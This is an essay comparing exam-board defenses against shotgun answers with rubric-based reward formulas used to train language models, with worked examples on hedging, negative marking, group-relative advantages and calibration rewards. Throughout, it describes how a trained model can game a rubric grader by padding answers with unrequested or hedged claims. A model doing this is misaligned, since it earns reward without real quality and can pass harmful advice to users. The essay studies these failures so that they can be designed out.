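# Where exam-grading defenses against shotgun answers fail to transfer to AI rubric rewards

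## How exams deter shotgun answers and how a rubric reward is computed

A shotgun answer offers many items in the hope that some will match what the marker credits. Exam boards defend against it by deducting marks for wrong answers, letting a wrong item cancel a correct one, giving nothing for two answers that contradict each other, or stopping after reading the number of responses the question asked for.

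Language models are now marked in a similar way during training. On open-ended questions, developers have a second model check each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Like exam candidates, models can learn to add material to gain points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which looks mainly at medical consultations, describes how a model can miss the decision that matters and recover the points with unrequested advice. The exam rules that might seem to solve this each work only under certain conditions, which were easy to overlook while the candidates were human.

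Suppose a question is worth one mark, and whoever answers it thinks one answer is 60% likely to be right and another 40%. Many science examiners let a wrong answer cancel a right one, so giving both answers earns 0, while giving only the likelier one earns 0.6 marks on average. If a language model instead grades the question on a single criterion, "names the correct answer", worth one point with no penalty for anything else, giving only the likelier answer still earns 0.6 on average, but giving both always earns 1.

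### How exam boards treat guesses and extra answers

Negative marking is the defense with the most explicit mathematics behind it. Frary (1988), in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives the usual formula. With R right answers, W wrong answers and k options per question,

score = R − W/(k − 1),

and a blank counts neither way. The deduction comes from a simple picture of guessing, in which a candidate either knows the answer or picks blindly. With four options a blind guesser gets about one question right for every three wrong, so taking off a third of a mark per error removes what the guessing brought in. A candidate who knows nothing and guesses on all 40 questions of a four-option test can expect 10 right and 30 wrong, and 10 − 30/3 is zero.

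Real exams use this rule. For GATE 2027, an Indian engineering exam, IIT Madras deducts 1/3 of a mark for a wrong answer to a one-mark multiple-choice question and 2/3 for a two-mark one. Careers360, an Indian education site, reports that these questions had four options in the 2026 edition, and for four options these are the standard deductions.

Under the standard deduction, a blind guess earns an average of zero, but an informed guess still gains marks. On a question with k options, a candidate whose chosen option has probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)/(k − 1), which is above zero whenever p is above 1/k. With four options, the candidate at 60% and 40% can expect 0.6 − 0.4/3, or about 0.47 of a mark, by choosing the likelier one. Frary gives a similar case: someone who can rule out one option on each of 15 four-option questions and guesses among the rest gains 1⅔ points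 on average. Exam boards can deduct more. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, compare three schemes for five-option questions. A blind guess earns an average of 0.20 points with no penalty, zero with the standard deduction, and −0.60 when a wrong answer loses a full point.

A deduction for wrong answers works only if it leads candidates to leave questions blank. Frary points out that when every candidate answers every question, the corrected scores are a linear rescaling of the number of right answers, so the candidates keep the same order. Pink and colleagues confirmed this in simulation, where all three marking schemes passed and failed exactly the same people once the pass marks were equivalent. Some candidates overreact to the deduction and, out of timidity, leave blanks where guessing would have helped their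 score.

Exams with negative marking also need a rule for candidates who mark more than one option. In India's civil service preliminary examination, NDTV reports, giving more than one answer to a question counts as a wrong answer and incurs the usual one-third deduction. GATE questions with several correct options carry no deduction for errors, but they give no partial marks either, so a candidate who ticks one wrong option gets no marks for the question.

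Shotgun answers are harder to deter in written questions, because candidates can list as many items as fit on the lines. *AS and A-level Chemistry Mark scheme instructions for examiners*, from the English exam board AQA, contains the best-known rule, which applies when a student gives more responses than the question asks for. AQA sums it up as "right + wrong = wrong". Each error negates a correct response, and a student whose errors equal or outnumber the marks available gets nothing.

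Suppose a two-mark question asks for two halogens. "Chlorine, bromine, oxygen" has two correct responses and one error, so it earns 1. Adding sulfur brings the number of errors to two, which equals the marks available, so the answer earns 0. Adding that chlorine is used in swimming pools would not lose a mark, because AQA does not penalise responses it considers neutral. Its mark schemes often list these after the word "Ignore".

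On this question, adding a third item never raises the score, so a student has no reason to add one, whatever their attitude to risk. A student with two correct halogens already has full marks. A student with one correct and one wrong answer scores 1, which stays at 1 if the third item is correct and falls to 0 if it is wrong. A student with two wrong answers scores 0 whatever the third item is.

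Because neutral material is exempt, the marker has to sort every surplus item into correct, wrong or harmless. Mark schemes help by listing in advance some of the wrong answers that are serious enough to cancel a correct one. Under AQA's definitions, "Do not allow" marks an answer so wrong that the student loses the mark even with the correct answer beside it. Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers* uses NOT in the same way, for an incorrect answer that "cancels another otherwise correct alternative". Cambridge's IGNORE label is for an incorrect answer that the marker can disregard, while AQA's covers material that is irrelevant or insufficient.

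The Welsh board uses a cruder method that is easier for markers to apply. When a question tells candidates to tick three statements, WJEC's *Understanding assessment instructions (rubric)* (here "rubric" means the instructions on the exam paper) tells examiners to credit the correct ticks and deduct one mark for each tick over three. A candidate who ticks four statements, three of them correct, gets 3 − 1 = 2 marks. The total cannot fall below zero.

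Consider a candidate who is sure of two statements and undecided between two options for the third, giving one a 60% chance of being right and the other 40%. Ticking both options earns 2 marks for certain, while ticking only the likelier one earns 2.6 on average. Hedging therefore lowers the expected score by 0.6 of a mark, as it did in the one-mark question.

WJEC applies the same deduction to written answers when the possible responses form a small closed set. Its example asks for three prime numbers between 1 and 10. A candidate who writes 2, 3, 4 and 5 has three correct answers but loses one mark for the surplus, leaving 2. A candidate who writes 2, 3, 5 and 7 has four correct answers and also loses one mark, leaving the full 3. The deduction depends on the number of answers, so an examiner can apply it without deciding whether the extra one is wrong. When the possible answers are many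 and loosely defined, WJEC makes no deduction, and examiners credit correct responses up to the maximum.

The floor at zero also means that a candidate whose deductions already cancel all the marks they earned can add more wrong answers without further penalty. This hardly matters in an exam, since someone at zero has little to gain by writing more. Some rubric rewards have the same floor.

OCR's *Mark Scheme for June 2022* (2022), for an AS-level biology paper, contains two rules that can conflict. Under the contradiction rule, a candidate who gives contradictory responses gets no mark, even if one of them is correct. Under the first-n rule, markers read from left to right and line by line until they have considered the n responses the question asks for, and leave the rest unmarked. OCR explains that the candidate is presumably "attempting to hedge their bets" and would otherwise benefit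 unduly.

For the candidate who is 60% sure of one answer and 40% sure of another, the contradiction rule gives an expected mark of 0 for writing both. The first-n rule gives 0.6, the same as committing to the favorite, provided the favorite comes first, because the marker ignores the second answer. This removes the gain from hedging without punishing it. On one question in the OCR paper, the credited answer is "arteriole" and the guidance is to mark the first answer only, so "arteriole, venule" earns the mark and "venule, arteriole" earns nothing. On multiple-choice questions, OCR gives no mark to a candidate who selects two options when only one is correct, because the marker cannot tell which came first.

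When candidates answer more optional questions than an OCR paper requires, examiners mark all of them and count the best permitted total. OCR reasons that such a candidate "has penalised themselves" by spending time on unnecessary questions. WJEC does the same with a choice between two questions. Keeping the best of several attempts is very generous to shotgun answering, and it is harmless here only because exam time is fixed.

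### From a list of criteria to a score

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its answers and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score is called the reward, and the model being trained is called the policy. A program can often score answers in mathematics and code by comparing a final number or running tests, but no such program exists for a question about a sick child. Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that rubric rewards fill this gap by splitting the judgment of quality into small questions that another language model can answer.

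The process starts with a prompt, the question or request given to the policy. Each prompt usually has its own rubric, often written by a language model, sometimes with help from experts. In one line of work that Wolfe describes, each rubric has between 7 and 20 criteria, and separate collections for medicine and science hold about 20,000 prompts each. Each criterion has a weight that reflects its importance, positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The grader, also called a judge or verifier, reads the answer and returns a yes or no for each criterion.

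A formula then turns the verdicts into one number. The most common method is additive scoring, in which the grader judges each criterion separately and the formula takes a weighted sum of the verdicts. (The alternative is to show the grader the whole list and ask for a single overall score.) If every weight is positive, the score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria, so it lies between 0 and 1.

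There are two common ways to handle negative criteria. For each prompt, let P be the sum of the positive weights and N the sum of the absolute values of the negative weights. For each answer, let a be the total positive weight it earns and b the total absolute value of the negative weights it triggers.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* subtracts the penalties and then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1:

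subtract and clip: reward = (a − b)/P, with anything below zero raised to zero.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that pays for each unwanted thing the answer avoids:

pay for avoidance: reward = (a + N − b)/(P + N).

This never drops below zero, so it needs no clipping. It is equivalent to replacing every negative criterion with a positive one that rewards the absence of the same behavior. For example, "recommends butter on the burn", at −5, becomes "does not recommend butter on the burn", at +5. Mahmoud and colleagues define the formula for both positive and negative weights, but the data in their experiments had only positive weights, for which the two formulas are the same.

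For a blank answer they differ a good deal. A blank meets no positive criterion and triggers no negative one, so a and b are both zero. Subtract and clip gives it 0, as an exam would. Pay for avoidance gives it N/(P + N), credit for all the mistakes it did not make. (The calculation assumes that the positive criteria all ask for something to be present and the negative ones all describe things an answer might contain. A negative criterion such as "fails to mention emergency care" would catch the blank as well.)

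In an invented example, a parent asks what to do about a toddler's burn. The rubric gives 5 points for advising the parent to cool the burn under running water, 3 for explaining when to go to hospital, and 2 for advising them to cover the burn with a clean dressing. It deducts 5 points for recommending butter or ice. The available points total P = 10, and the possible deductions total N = 5.

| Answer | a | b | Subtract and clip | Pay for avoidance |
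|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running water and when to go to hospital | 8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| All three good points, and butter | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| A dressing, and butter | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

On the points this rubric covers, the answer that recommends a dressing and butter would leave the child worse off than no answer. Pay for avoidance scores it below a blank answer. Subtract and clip scores it the same as a blank one because the floor hides the difference, just as WJEC's floor means the next wrong tick loses no marks.

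Both formulas can also make hedging score worse than committing in the opening case, as the exam does, if the rubric has a negative criterion for the rival answer. Suppose the correct answer has a weight of +1 and the rival −1. Committing to the favorite then scores 0.6 on average under either formula. Writing down both answers scores 0 under subtract and clip. Under pay for avoidance it scores 0.5, the same as a blank, so the hedger does only 0.1 worse than the candidate who commits, and the gap would vanish if the two answers were equally likely. However, someone has to anticipate the rival and write it into the rubric, as an examiner does with a NOT line in a mark scheme. If nobody does, the hedger gets the full point.

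### How training uses the score

Developers commonly use the reward to update the policy through group-relative training, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). This method compares several answers to the same prompt.

1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses 64 at a time.
2. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, 8 in that study. They differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
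3. The grader checks every answer against the prompt's rubric, and the formula turns the verdicts into rewards.
4. For each answer, the trainer subtracts the average reward of its group and, in the usual version, divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage: positive if the answer beat its group, negative if it fell short.
5. The trainer adjusts the policy so that the words of answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the words of the others less likely. Limits on the size of each adjustment keep the training stable, and some trainers add a penalty for drifting away from the original model.

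The next round starts from the adjusted policy. With the settings in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a training run of 300 rounds produces 153,600 graded answers.

The basic method applies one advantage to every word of an answer, so a padded paragraph at the end gets the same advantage as a good opening, whether or not the padding raised the reward. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

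The same procedure applies to the opening case, where the rubric has a single positive criterion and no penalty. Suppose four of eight answers to a prompt name only the favorite, two name only the rival, and two name both. If the favorite is correct, six answers score 1 and two score 0, and each answer that names both has an advantage of about +0.58. If the rival is correct, four score 1 and four score 0, and the advantage of naming both is +1. Training therefore makes hedging more likely whichever answer is right, whereas it makes committing to the favorite more likely when the favorite is right and less likely when it isn't.

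If the list rule is applied to the same eight answers, naming both the favorite and the rival earns 0. The hedged answers then have an advantage of −1 if the favorite is correct and about −0.58 if the rival is, so hedging becomes less likely in both cases. Changing the marking rule can therefore reverse what the model learns, provided the grader applies the rule correctly.

Comparing rewards within a group also removes some apparent differences between formulas. Adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged once the trainer has divided by the standard deviation. The "pay for avoidance" formula is the net score a − b with a constant added and a different divisor. The 0.33 it gives a blank answer is therefore not a bonus in itself, and the two formulas produce identical advantages in any group where no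 answer scores below zero.

When the four burn answers are scored as a group, the blank and the harmful dressing-with-butter answer both have an advantage of −0.95 under subtract and clip, so training discourages them equally. Under pay for avoidance, the blank has −0.59 and the dressing-with-butter answer has −1.29. The answer with three good points and butter is above average under both formulas, at +0.51 and +0.59, so training makes the whole answer more likely, including the butter.

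The same arithmetic applies to negative marking. If every answer in a group commits to an option, scoring the wrong ones at −1/3 instead of 0 rescales and shifts the rewards, which leaves every advantage unchanged. For the same reason, Pink and colleagues' simulated candidates, who answered every question, each got the same pass or fail result under every scheme. The deduction affects training only when some answers are blank or when the rule scores hedged answers differently from wrong ones.

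### What each exam rule depends on

The exam rules developed around a candidate who sits the paper once, under a time limit, and cannot try out variations of an answer on the marker. The policy can try out variations thousands of times, and each round carries over what scored well in the last. This difference affects every line of the table below, especially the rules that need a marker's judgment, because repeated attempts can turn up errors that a marker misses.

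| Exam rule | Conditions it depends on |
|---|---|
| Negative marking of 1/(k − 1) | A fixed number of options; a candidate who dislikes losing marks enough to leave blanks |
| List rule | A known number of responses; a marker who recognizes errors and can tell them from neutral remarks |
| One mark off per surplus response | A known number of responses and a small set of possible answers; the marker only has to count |
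| NOT and "Do not allow" | A mark scheme whose authors foresaw the wrong answer; few attempts, so that candidates cannot search for the ones they left out |
| Contradiction rule | A marker who notices that two statements cannot both be true |
| First-n rule | A known number of responses, in an order the marker can follow |
| Best of the optional answers | Few attempts, because each one uses up exam time |

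## Wrong-answer penalties for a model that does not fear losing marks

Whether negative marking leads candidates to leave blanks depends on how they weigh a lost mark against a gained one. We can isolate this attitude by assuming a grader that recognizes every right answer, wrong answer and refusal to answer.

### When answering pays

Let a right answer earn 1, a blank 0 and a wrong answer −L. A candidate whose best answer has probability p of being right can expect

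p − (1 − p)L

from giving it. This is above zero when p is above L/(1 + L). Call that break-even confidence t. Solving for L gives the penalty that makes answering pay only above t:

L = t/(1 − t).

For answering to be worthwhile only above 50% confidence, the penalty must be 1 mark. A 75% threshold needs 3 marks and a 90% threshold needs 9. The standard deduction for four options, a third of a mark, sets the threshold at only 25%. Someone who is 30% sure of the best option can expect 0.3 − 0.7/3, or about 0.067 of a mark, by choosing it, which is slightly better than the zero for a blank.

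Budescu and Bar-Hillel showed in *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993) that under scoring formulas of this kind, choosing the likeliest option never gives a candidate a lower expected score than omitting the question. With four options, the likeliest has at least a 25% chance of being right by the candidate's own estimate, which is enough to break even.

Open questions have no fixed number of options, k, from which to calculate a deduction. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday and guesses a date, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right. A penalty just above 1/364 of a mark would make the expected score for that guess negative, but a guess at 5% confidence would still have a positive expected score. The developer therefore has to decide how confident the model should be before it answers, and set the penalty from that.

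Candidates who dislike losing marks have a higher threshold than the formula gives. If someone counts each lost mark as λ marks, they answer only when p is above λL/(1 + λL). For a person who counts losses double, the four-option threshold rises from 25% to 40%, so they leave the question blank when they are 30% sure. Reinforcement learning raises the average reward, which weighs lost and gained marks equally. This makes λ equal to 1 for the model, so training should lead it to answer when it has a 30% chance of being right.

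### How strongly people react to a deduction

In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga (2012) ran a laboratory experiment that gave 406 people 20 four-option history questions from practice papers for the SAT II, a set of American college admission tests. Some subjects lost a quarter of a mark for each wrong answer and the others lost nothing. With the quarter-mark penalty, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 20%. A blind guess had a 25% chance and gained 0.0625 of a mark on average, so a subject maximizing their expected score would never have left a blank in either group.

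Without a penalty, all but one subject answered every question. With the penalty, subjects skipped an average of 2.87 of the 20 questions, or 1.62 when the experimenter presented them as a real SAT test. Skipping makes sense for someone with no idea of the answer only if they weigh a lost mark at least a third more than a gained one. The threshold is higher for someone with some idea of the answer, as many of the subjects who skipped questions presumably had.

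Women skipped more questions than men, on average 3.68 versus 2.00 in the plain version and 2.04 versus 1.06 in the SAT version. Baldiga measured attitudes to risk separately, by offering gambles with the same payoffs as the questions. According to the published version of *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, those attitudes explain less than half of the gap, so dislike of risk isn't the only reason people skip questions.

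The money at stake was only 50 cents a point. The dislike of losing looks weaker on Turkey's university entrance exam, where a fraction of a mark can decide a place. Akyol, Key and Krishna (2016) studied a version of the exam in *Hit or Miss?*, with 180 five-option questions and a quarter-mark deduction for each wrong answer, which again puts the threshold at 20%. They had no record of individual answers, so they inferred attitudes to risk from the pattern of total scores. In a summary on VoxEU, an economics site, they report that a high-ability man skips a question unless he is about 26% sure of the answer, and a high-ability woman unless she is about 27% sure. By the formula above, they weigh a lost mark about 1.4 or 1.5 times as heavily as a gained one. Students with lower expected scores were less cautious.

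A Turkish candidate who is 26% confident in an answer gives up 0.075 of a mark by leaving the question blank, slightly more than the 0.067 in the 30% case. But few questions fall in the narrow band between 20% and 26%. Akyol and colleagues estimate that removing the penalty would raise women's share of the top 5% of scorers from 39.9% to 40.2%.

In *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, Coffman and Klinowski (2020) found that when Chile removed the penalties from its national entrance exam, a large gender gap in skipped questions shrank. Gaps in scores also narrowed, mainly among high performers. An earlier mishap in Chile is more direct evidence that candidates respond to what they are told about wrong answers. *Liceo de San Bernardo*, a notice from CRUCH, the country's council of university rectors, concerns 439 candidates whose instructions stated that wrong answers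 would not lose them marks. They left significantly fewer blanks than other candidates.

Researchers disagree about whether exams should use penalties. Budescu and Bar-Hillel prefer counting right answers, partly because that method is robust to differences in candidates' motives. In *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests*, Espinosa and Gardeazabal (2010) use simulations to find that the best penalty is relatively high, because the disadvantage to cautious candidates is small compared with the measurement error the penalty prevents. The Turkish estimates support them, since raising the deduction from 0.25 to 1 mark improved precision about as much as lengthening a 45-question test to 70 questions. *Efficient Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* even treats dislike of losing as helpful to examiners, because it leads candidates to omit more of the answers that carry little information.

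This part of the problem is easy to fix, because a developer can make up for the model's lack of fear with a larger deduction. To make a model with λ = 1 stop answering below 26% confidence, as the strong Turkish men do, the penalty has to rise from 0.25 to about 0.35. The usual objection to high penalties, that they are unfair to cautious candidates, does not apply when there is only one candidate.

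However, a confidence threshold between 20% and 30% is far too low for most uses of a language model. A wrong exam answer harms nobody, but someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction may act on the reply, and a reply given at 30% confidence is wrong seven times in ten.

### Telling a model what an error costs

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models bluff for the same reason students do. Most tests that developers use to compare models give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) examined ten influential evaluations and found only one that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and the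 credit was minimal.

They propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. "Rubric" here means the scoring rule for right answers, errors and abstentions. For example, the prompt might specify that an error loses 3 points, or equivalently that abstaining earns 75% of the credit. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as the Chilean candidates did.

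Kalai and colleagues tested the idea in February 2026 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with four frontier models of the time. They did no training and changed only the prompts. The table gives average scores with 1 point deducted for each error. In the last column, the model answered twice and abstained if it judged its answers inconsistent.

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Stated, with consistency check |
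|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

All four models scored better once the prompt stated the penalty, and in all cases but one they abstained more as the stated threshold rose. They still answered far too often. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points per error, all four had negative average scores without the consistency check, so abstaining on all 4,326 questions would have scored higher. Stating the penalty doesn't help much if the model poorly estimates its chance of being right. The consistency check raised scores further because it gave the models better information about their own reliability.

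The same paper compares two smaller OpenAI models. With no scoring rule in the prompt, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and left the rest unanswered. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. o4-mini ranks first if only right answers count, but any penalty above about 0.08 of a point per error reverses the order. Under instructions to guess because only right answers counted, the share of questions GPT-5-mini left unanswered fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instructions. Only about 10% of the extra guesses were right, so leaving those questions unanswered had been sensible under almost any penalty.

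Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so even a model that behaves well when told the stakes needs a default for when it isn't told. A penalty that the prompt doesn't mention can't influence answers in a one-off test, but it can in training, because the reward still shapes the next version of the model. However, the trainer compares answers within a group, which can change the penalty's effect.

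### What comparing answers does to the penalty

When no answer in a group abstains, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty for wrong answers, however large it is. In a group of eight answers, two right and six wrong, scoring right answers 1 and wrong ones 0 gives advantages of +1.73 for a right answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. If wrong answers score −9 instead, the advantages are the same, even though that penalty should make a model abstain whenever it is less than 90% sure.

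Some trainers subtract the group average without dividing by the standard deviation. The penalty then enlarges all eight advantages by the same factor, which makes the update larger but doesn't change its direction. The model still isn't encouraged to abstain, because none of the eight answers abstained.

The result changes when even one answer in the group is "I don't know". The next table shows a group with two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know".

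| Penalty for an error | Break-even confidence | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Advantage of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1/3 | 25% | +1.70 | −0.67 | −0.07 |
| 1 | 50% | +1.60 | −0.73 | +0.44 |
| 9 | 90% | +1.36 | −0.77 | +1.15 |

Two of the seven attempts (29%) were right. Abstaining has a positive advantage when the threshold is above 29% and a negative one when it is below. The procedure therefore compares the threshold with how often the model's sampled answers were right, so the model doesn't have to report its confidence. The estimate is rough because there are only eight answers.

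A model that almost never abstains produces few groups like this one. At o4-mini's non-answer rate of 2.6% on SimpleQA, fewer than one in five groups of eight responses would contain an abstention if abstentions were spread evenly over questions. Open rubrics might help. GPT-5-mini's abstention rate ranged from almost zero to nearly two thirds depending on the prompt, so wording that invites abstention could supply the examples the comparison needs.

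Group comparison also removes the difference between penalizing errors and rewarding blanks, which matters to people. Deducting L for an error and giving credit of t for a blank are the same rule on two scales. Correct, blank and wrong answers score 1, 0 and −L under the first, and 1, t and 0 under the second. Gardeazabal and Espinosa (2007) showed that the two rules are equivalent only for candidates who are indifferent to risk, and exam-takers in their field experiment responded differently to them. In about 10,000 mathematics tests, Iriberri and Rey-Biel (*Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls*) found that women left more blanks than men when blanks earned a mark. For a model in group-relative training with the usual division by the standard deviation, the two rules give identical advantages, so a developer can use whichever is easier to explain in a prompt.

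#### A floor at zero

Many rubric rewards raise negative scores to zero. On a question with a single answer, this cancels negative marking, because a wrong answer that would have scored −L scores 0, the same as a blank. The group in the table therefore gets the advantages in the first row, whatever the intended penalty.

When a rubric's total score has a floor of zero, having several criteria gives some protection, because an error can cancel points that the answer earned elsewhere. Once those points are gone, further errors don't lower the score. Suppose an answer has earned 4 points out of 10 and lost 5, for a total of −1, and one more claim would earn 3 points if right and lose 5 if wrong. Without the floor, adding the claim raises the expected score only if the model's confidence is above 5/(3 + 5), or 62.5%. With the floor, the answer scores 0 without the claim, 2 out of 10 (0.2) if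 the claim is right, and 0 if it is wrong, so adding the claim raises the expected score at any confidence above zero.

Now suppose eight answers all stand at −1, and four of them add the claim, with one of the four turning out right. Under the floor, the correct guess scores 0.2 and the other seven answers score 0. The four that guessed have an average advantage of +0.38, and the four that stopped have −0.38. Without the floor, the average advantages are −0.52 for guessing and +0.52 for stopping. The floor therefore trains the model to guess when it would otherwise learn to stop. The "pay for avoidance" formula needs no floor, so it doesn't have this problem.

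#### When abstaining takes over

Although a bigger penalty can replace fear, a very big one may teach the model to abstain too often. Suppose the penalty for an error is 9 points and a group has five right answers, two wrong ones and one abstention. The model was right in 71% of its attempts, which many users would find useful, but abstaining still has an advantage of +0.38. The right answers have an advantage of +0.61, so the model may learn the answer to this question. But the habit of abstaining is more likely to carry over to new questions where the model cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. At penalties of 3 and 9, the four frontier models on SimpleQA would have scored higher by always abstaining, so abstaining on every question would be an easy improvement at the start of training with those penalties.

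Once a model abstains often, dividing by the standard deviation distorts the threshold for answering. In a group with seven abstentions and one attempt, the attempt has an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the size of the penalty. On average, training then favors answering only if the attempt has more than a 50% chance of being right. With a penalty of 1/3, the threshold should be 25%, so a model with a 40% chance of being right should answer, but training in such a group pushes it toward abstaining. If the model starts out answering nearly everything, the same rule pushes it to keep answering, so the outcome can depend on the starting point.

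A penalty of exactly 1 avoids this distortion, because the rewards for right and wrong answers are then equally far from the reward for a blank, and the threshold stays at 50% however many answers are blank. Subtracting the average reward without dividing also preserves the intended threshold. Neither remedy helps when all eight answers are blank and earn the same reward.

### Paying for abstention or for honest confidence

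TruthRL (Wei and colleagues, 2025) trains a model by scoring a right answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, then comparing the scores within groups. Wei and colleagues report fewer fabricated answers than with a reward for correctness alone. Under this fixed penalty, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold is sensible for trivia but too low for a question about the maximum dose of a medicine.

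Another approach asks the model to give its answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1. Damani and colleagues' RLCR, also from 2025, adds a calibration score to the reward for correctness. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = c − (q − c)².

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². Its slope in q is 2(p − q), so the expected reward is highest when q equals p, where it is p². For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.09 if the model states 30% confidence and −0.40 if it claims certainty. Because p² rises with p, the model also maximizes its expected reward by giving its most likely answer. In the opening case, an honest 60% on the favorite has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0.16 for an honest 40% on the rival.

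The correctness term in this formula is essential. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can be perfectly calibrated while always being wrong, as long as it states 0% confidence in each answer. A reward based only on calibration would give such a model full marks, whereas this formula gives it nothing.

Exam researchers have long known about scoring rules that reward honest probabilities, but according to VoxEU, these rules are often hard to use effectively. They may suit models better than students, because a model can easily state a probability after every answer. Damani and colleagues report that training with such a rule improved calibration without reducing accuracy, while ordinary training on correctness made calibration worse.

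Group comparison limits this reward too. If all eight answers state 90% confidence, and two are right and six wrong, the rewards take only two values, 0.99 and −0.81. The advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58, the same as if the trainer had ignored confidence. The calibration signal depends on answers in the group stating different confidences, just as the effect of a penalty depends on some answers abstaining.

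### From one fact to a long answer

These tests mostly use questions with one correct answer and a clear way to decline. Kalai and colleagues call their division of answers into correct, incorrect and abstaining deliberately simple. But a parent who asks about a burn needs several pieces of advice, and a model may be sure of only some of it. Declining the whole question would withhold the good advice, so the trainer wants the model to leave out or qualify the doubtful parts.

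Graders that judge whole answers may discourage a model from admitting that it doesn't know. WildBench, the only evaluation in the 2026 survey that gives some credit for uncertainty, uses a model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with issues such as factual errors or fabrications gets 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues infer that "I don't know" could score below an answer containing falsehoods. That would be the reverse of negative marking, though the instructions are an ordinary attempt to describe helpfulness.

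Even on short questions, it can be hard to separate answering from abstaining. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, removed a key detail from 142 factual questions, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models asked for clarification or declined 33.7% of the time. They answered the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. The prompts asked for accurate and concise answers and stated no penalty, so the results show how these models behave by default.

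A reward for abstention would have to cover requests for clarification as well as "I don't know". Sadi and colleagues had to reclassify 247 replies after finding that human raters had marked many such requests as wrong. Across complete and incomplete questions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". If a trainer rewards only outright abstention, a model gains nothing by hedging the answers it does give.

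The threshold formula extends to longer answers if the rubric treats each claim as a separate question. A claim that earns w points when right and loses v when wrong raises the expected score if the model's confidence in it is above v/(v + w), as long as the score has no floor. In the burn example, the threshold would be 50% for advice worth 5 points if right and −5 if wrong. If no negative criterion covers the particular mistake, v is zero, and any claim with some chance of earning points is worth adding.

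## Extra material when the question sets no number of answers

When an exam question asks for two halogens, a marker can see that a third answer is surplus. A parent who types "My baby has a fever" sets no number. A good reply might contain two pieces of advice or ten, so a marker cannot tell from the count whether any of the advice is surplus.

### What is left of the list rule

AQA applies its list rule only to questions that require a set number of responses. That number also limits what a student can gain, because two correct halogens already earn full marks. The fever question has no such limit. The rubric isn't in the policy's input, and its criteria might mention fluids, clothing or signs of dehydration, so each further piece of advice has some chance of earning points.

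The list rule also works only if a marker can tell the responses apart. "Chlorine, bromine, oxygen" is plainly three responses, but "Give her paracetamol if she seems uncomfortable, at the dose for her weight, but call a doctor first if she is under three months old" could be one piece of advice, two or four.

Without a requested number, the rule only has each wrong answer cancel a correct one, so six correct pieces of advice and two wrong ones would score 6 − 2 = 4. This is negative marking with a one-mark penalty for each wrong claim, so adding a claim that would earn a mark if right raises the expected score when confidence in it is above 50%. Marking also becomes harder, because a marker can spot a wrong halogen by knowing one short group of elements but needs to know a good deal of pediatrics to spot wrong advice about a baby's fever.

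### Four kinds of extra material

Extra material can be wrong, contradictory, neutral, or correct but unrequested. The table gives an invented example of each from a reply about the fever.

| Extra material | Example | Exam rules | Rubric with only positive criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "Give her a little aspirin" | Cancels a correct response | No effect |
| Contradictory | "Go to hospital now", then "you can safely wait until Monday" | No mark | Full credit for the statement the rubric wants |
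| Neutral | "A fever can be worrying for parents" | No effect | No effect |
| Correct but unrequested | "Keep her vaccinations up to date" | No effect | Points if a criterion happens to mention it |

The exam rules penalize only wrong or contradictory material. WJEC's deduction for surplus answers comes closest to an exception, but a candidate whose answers are all correct still gets full marks.

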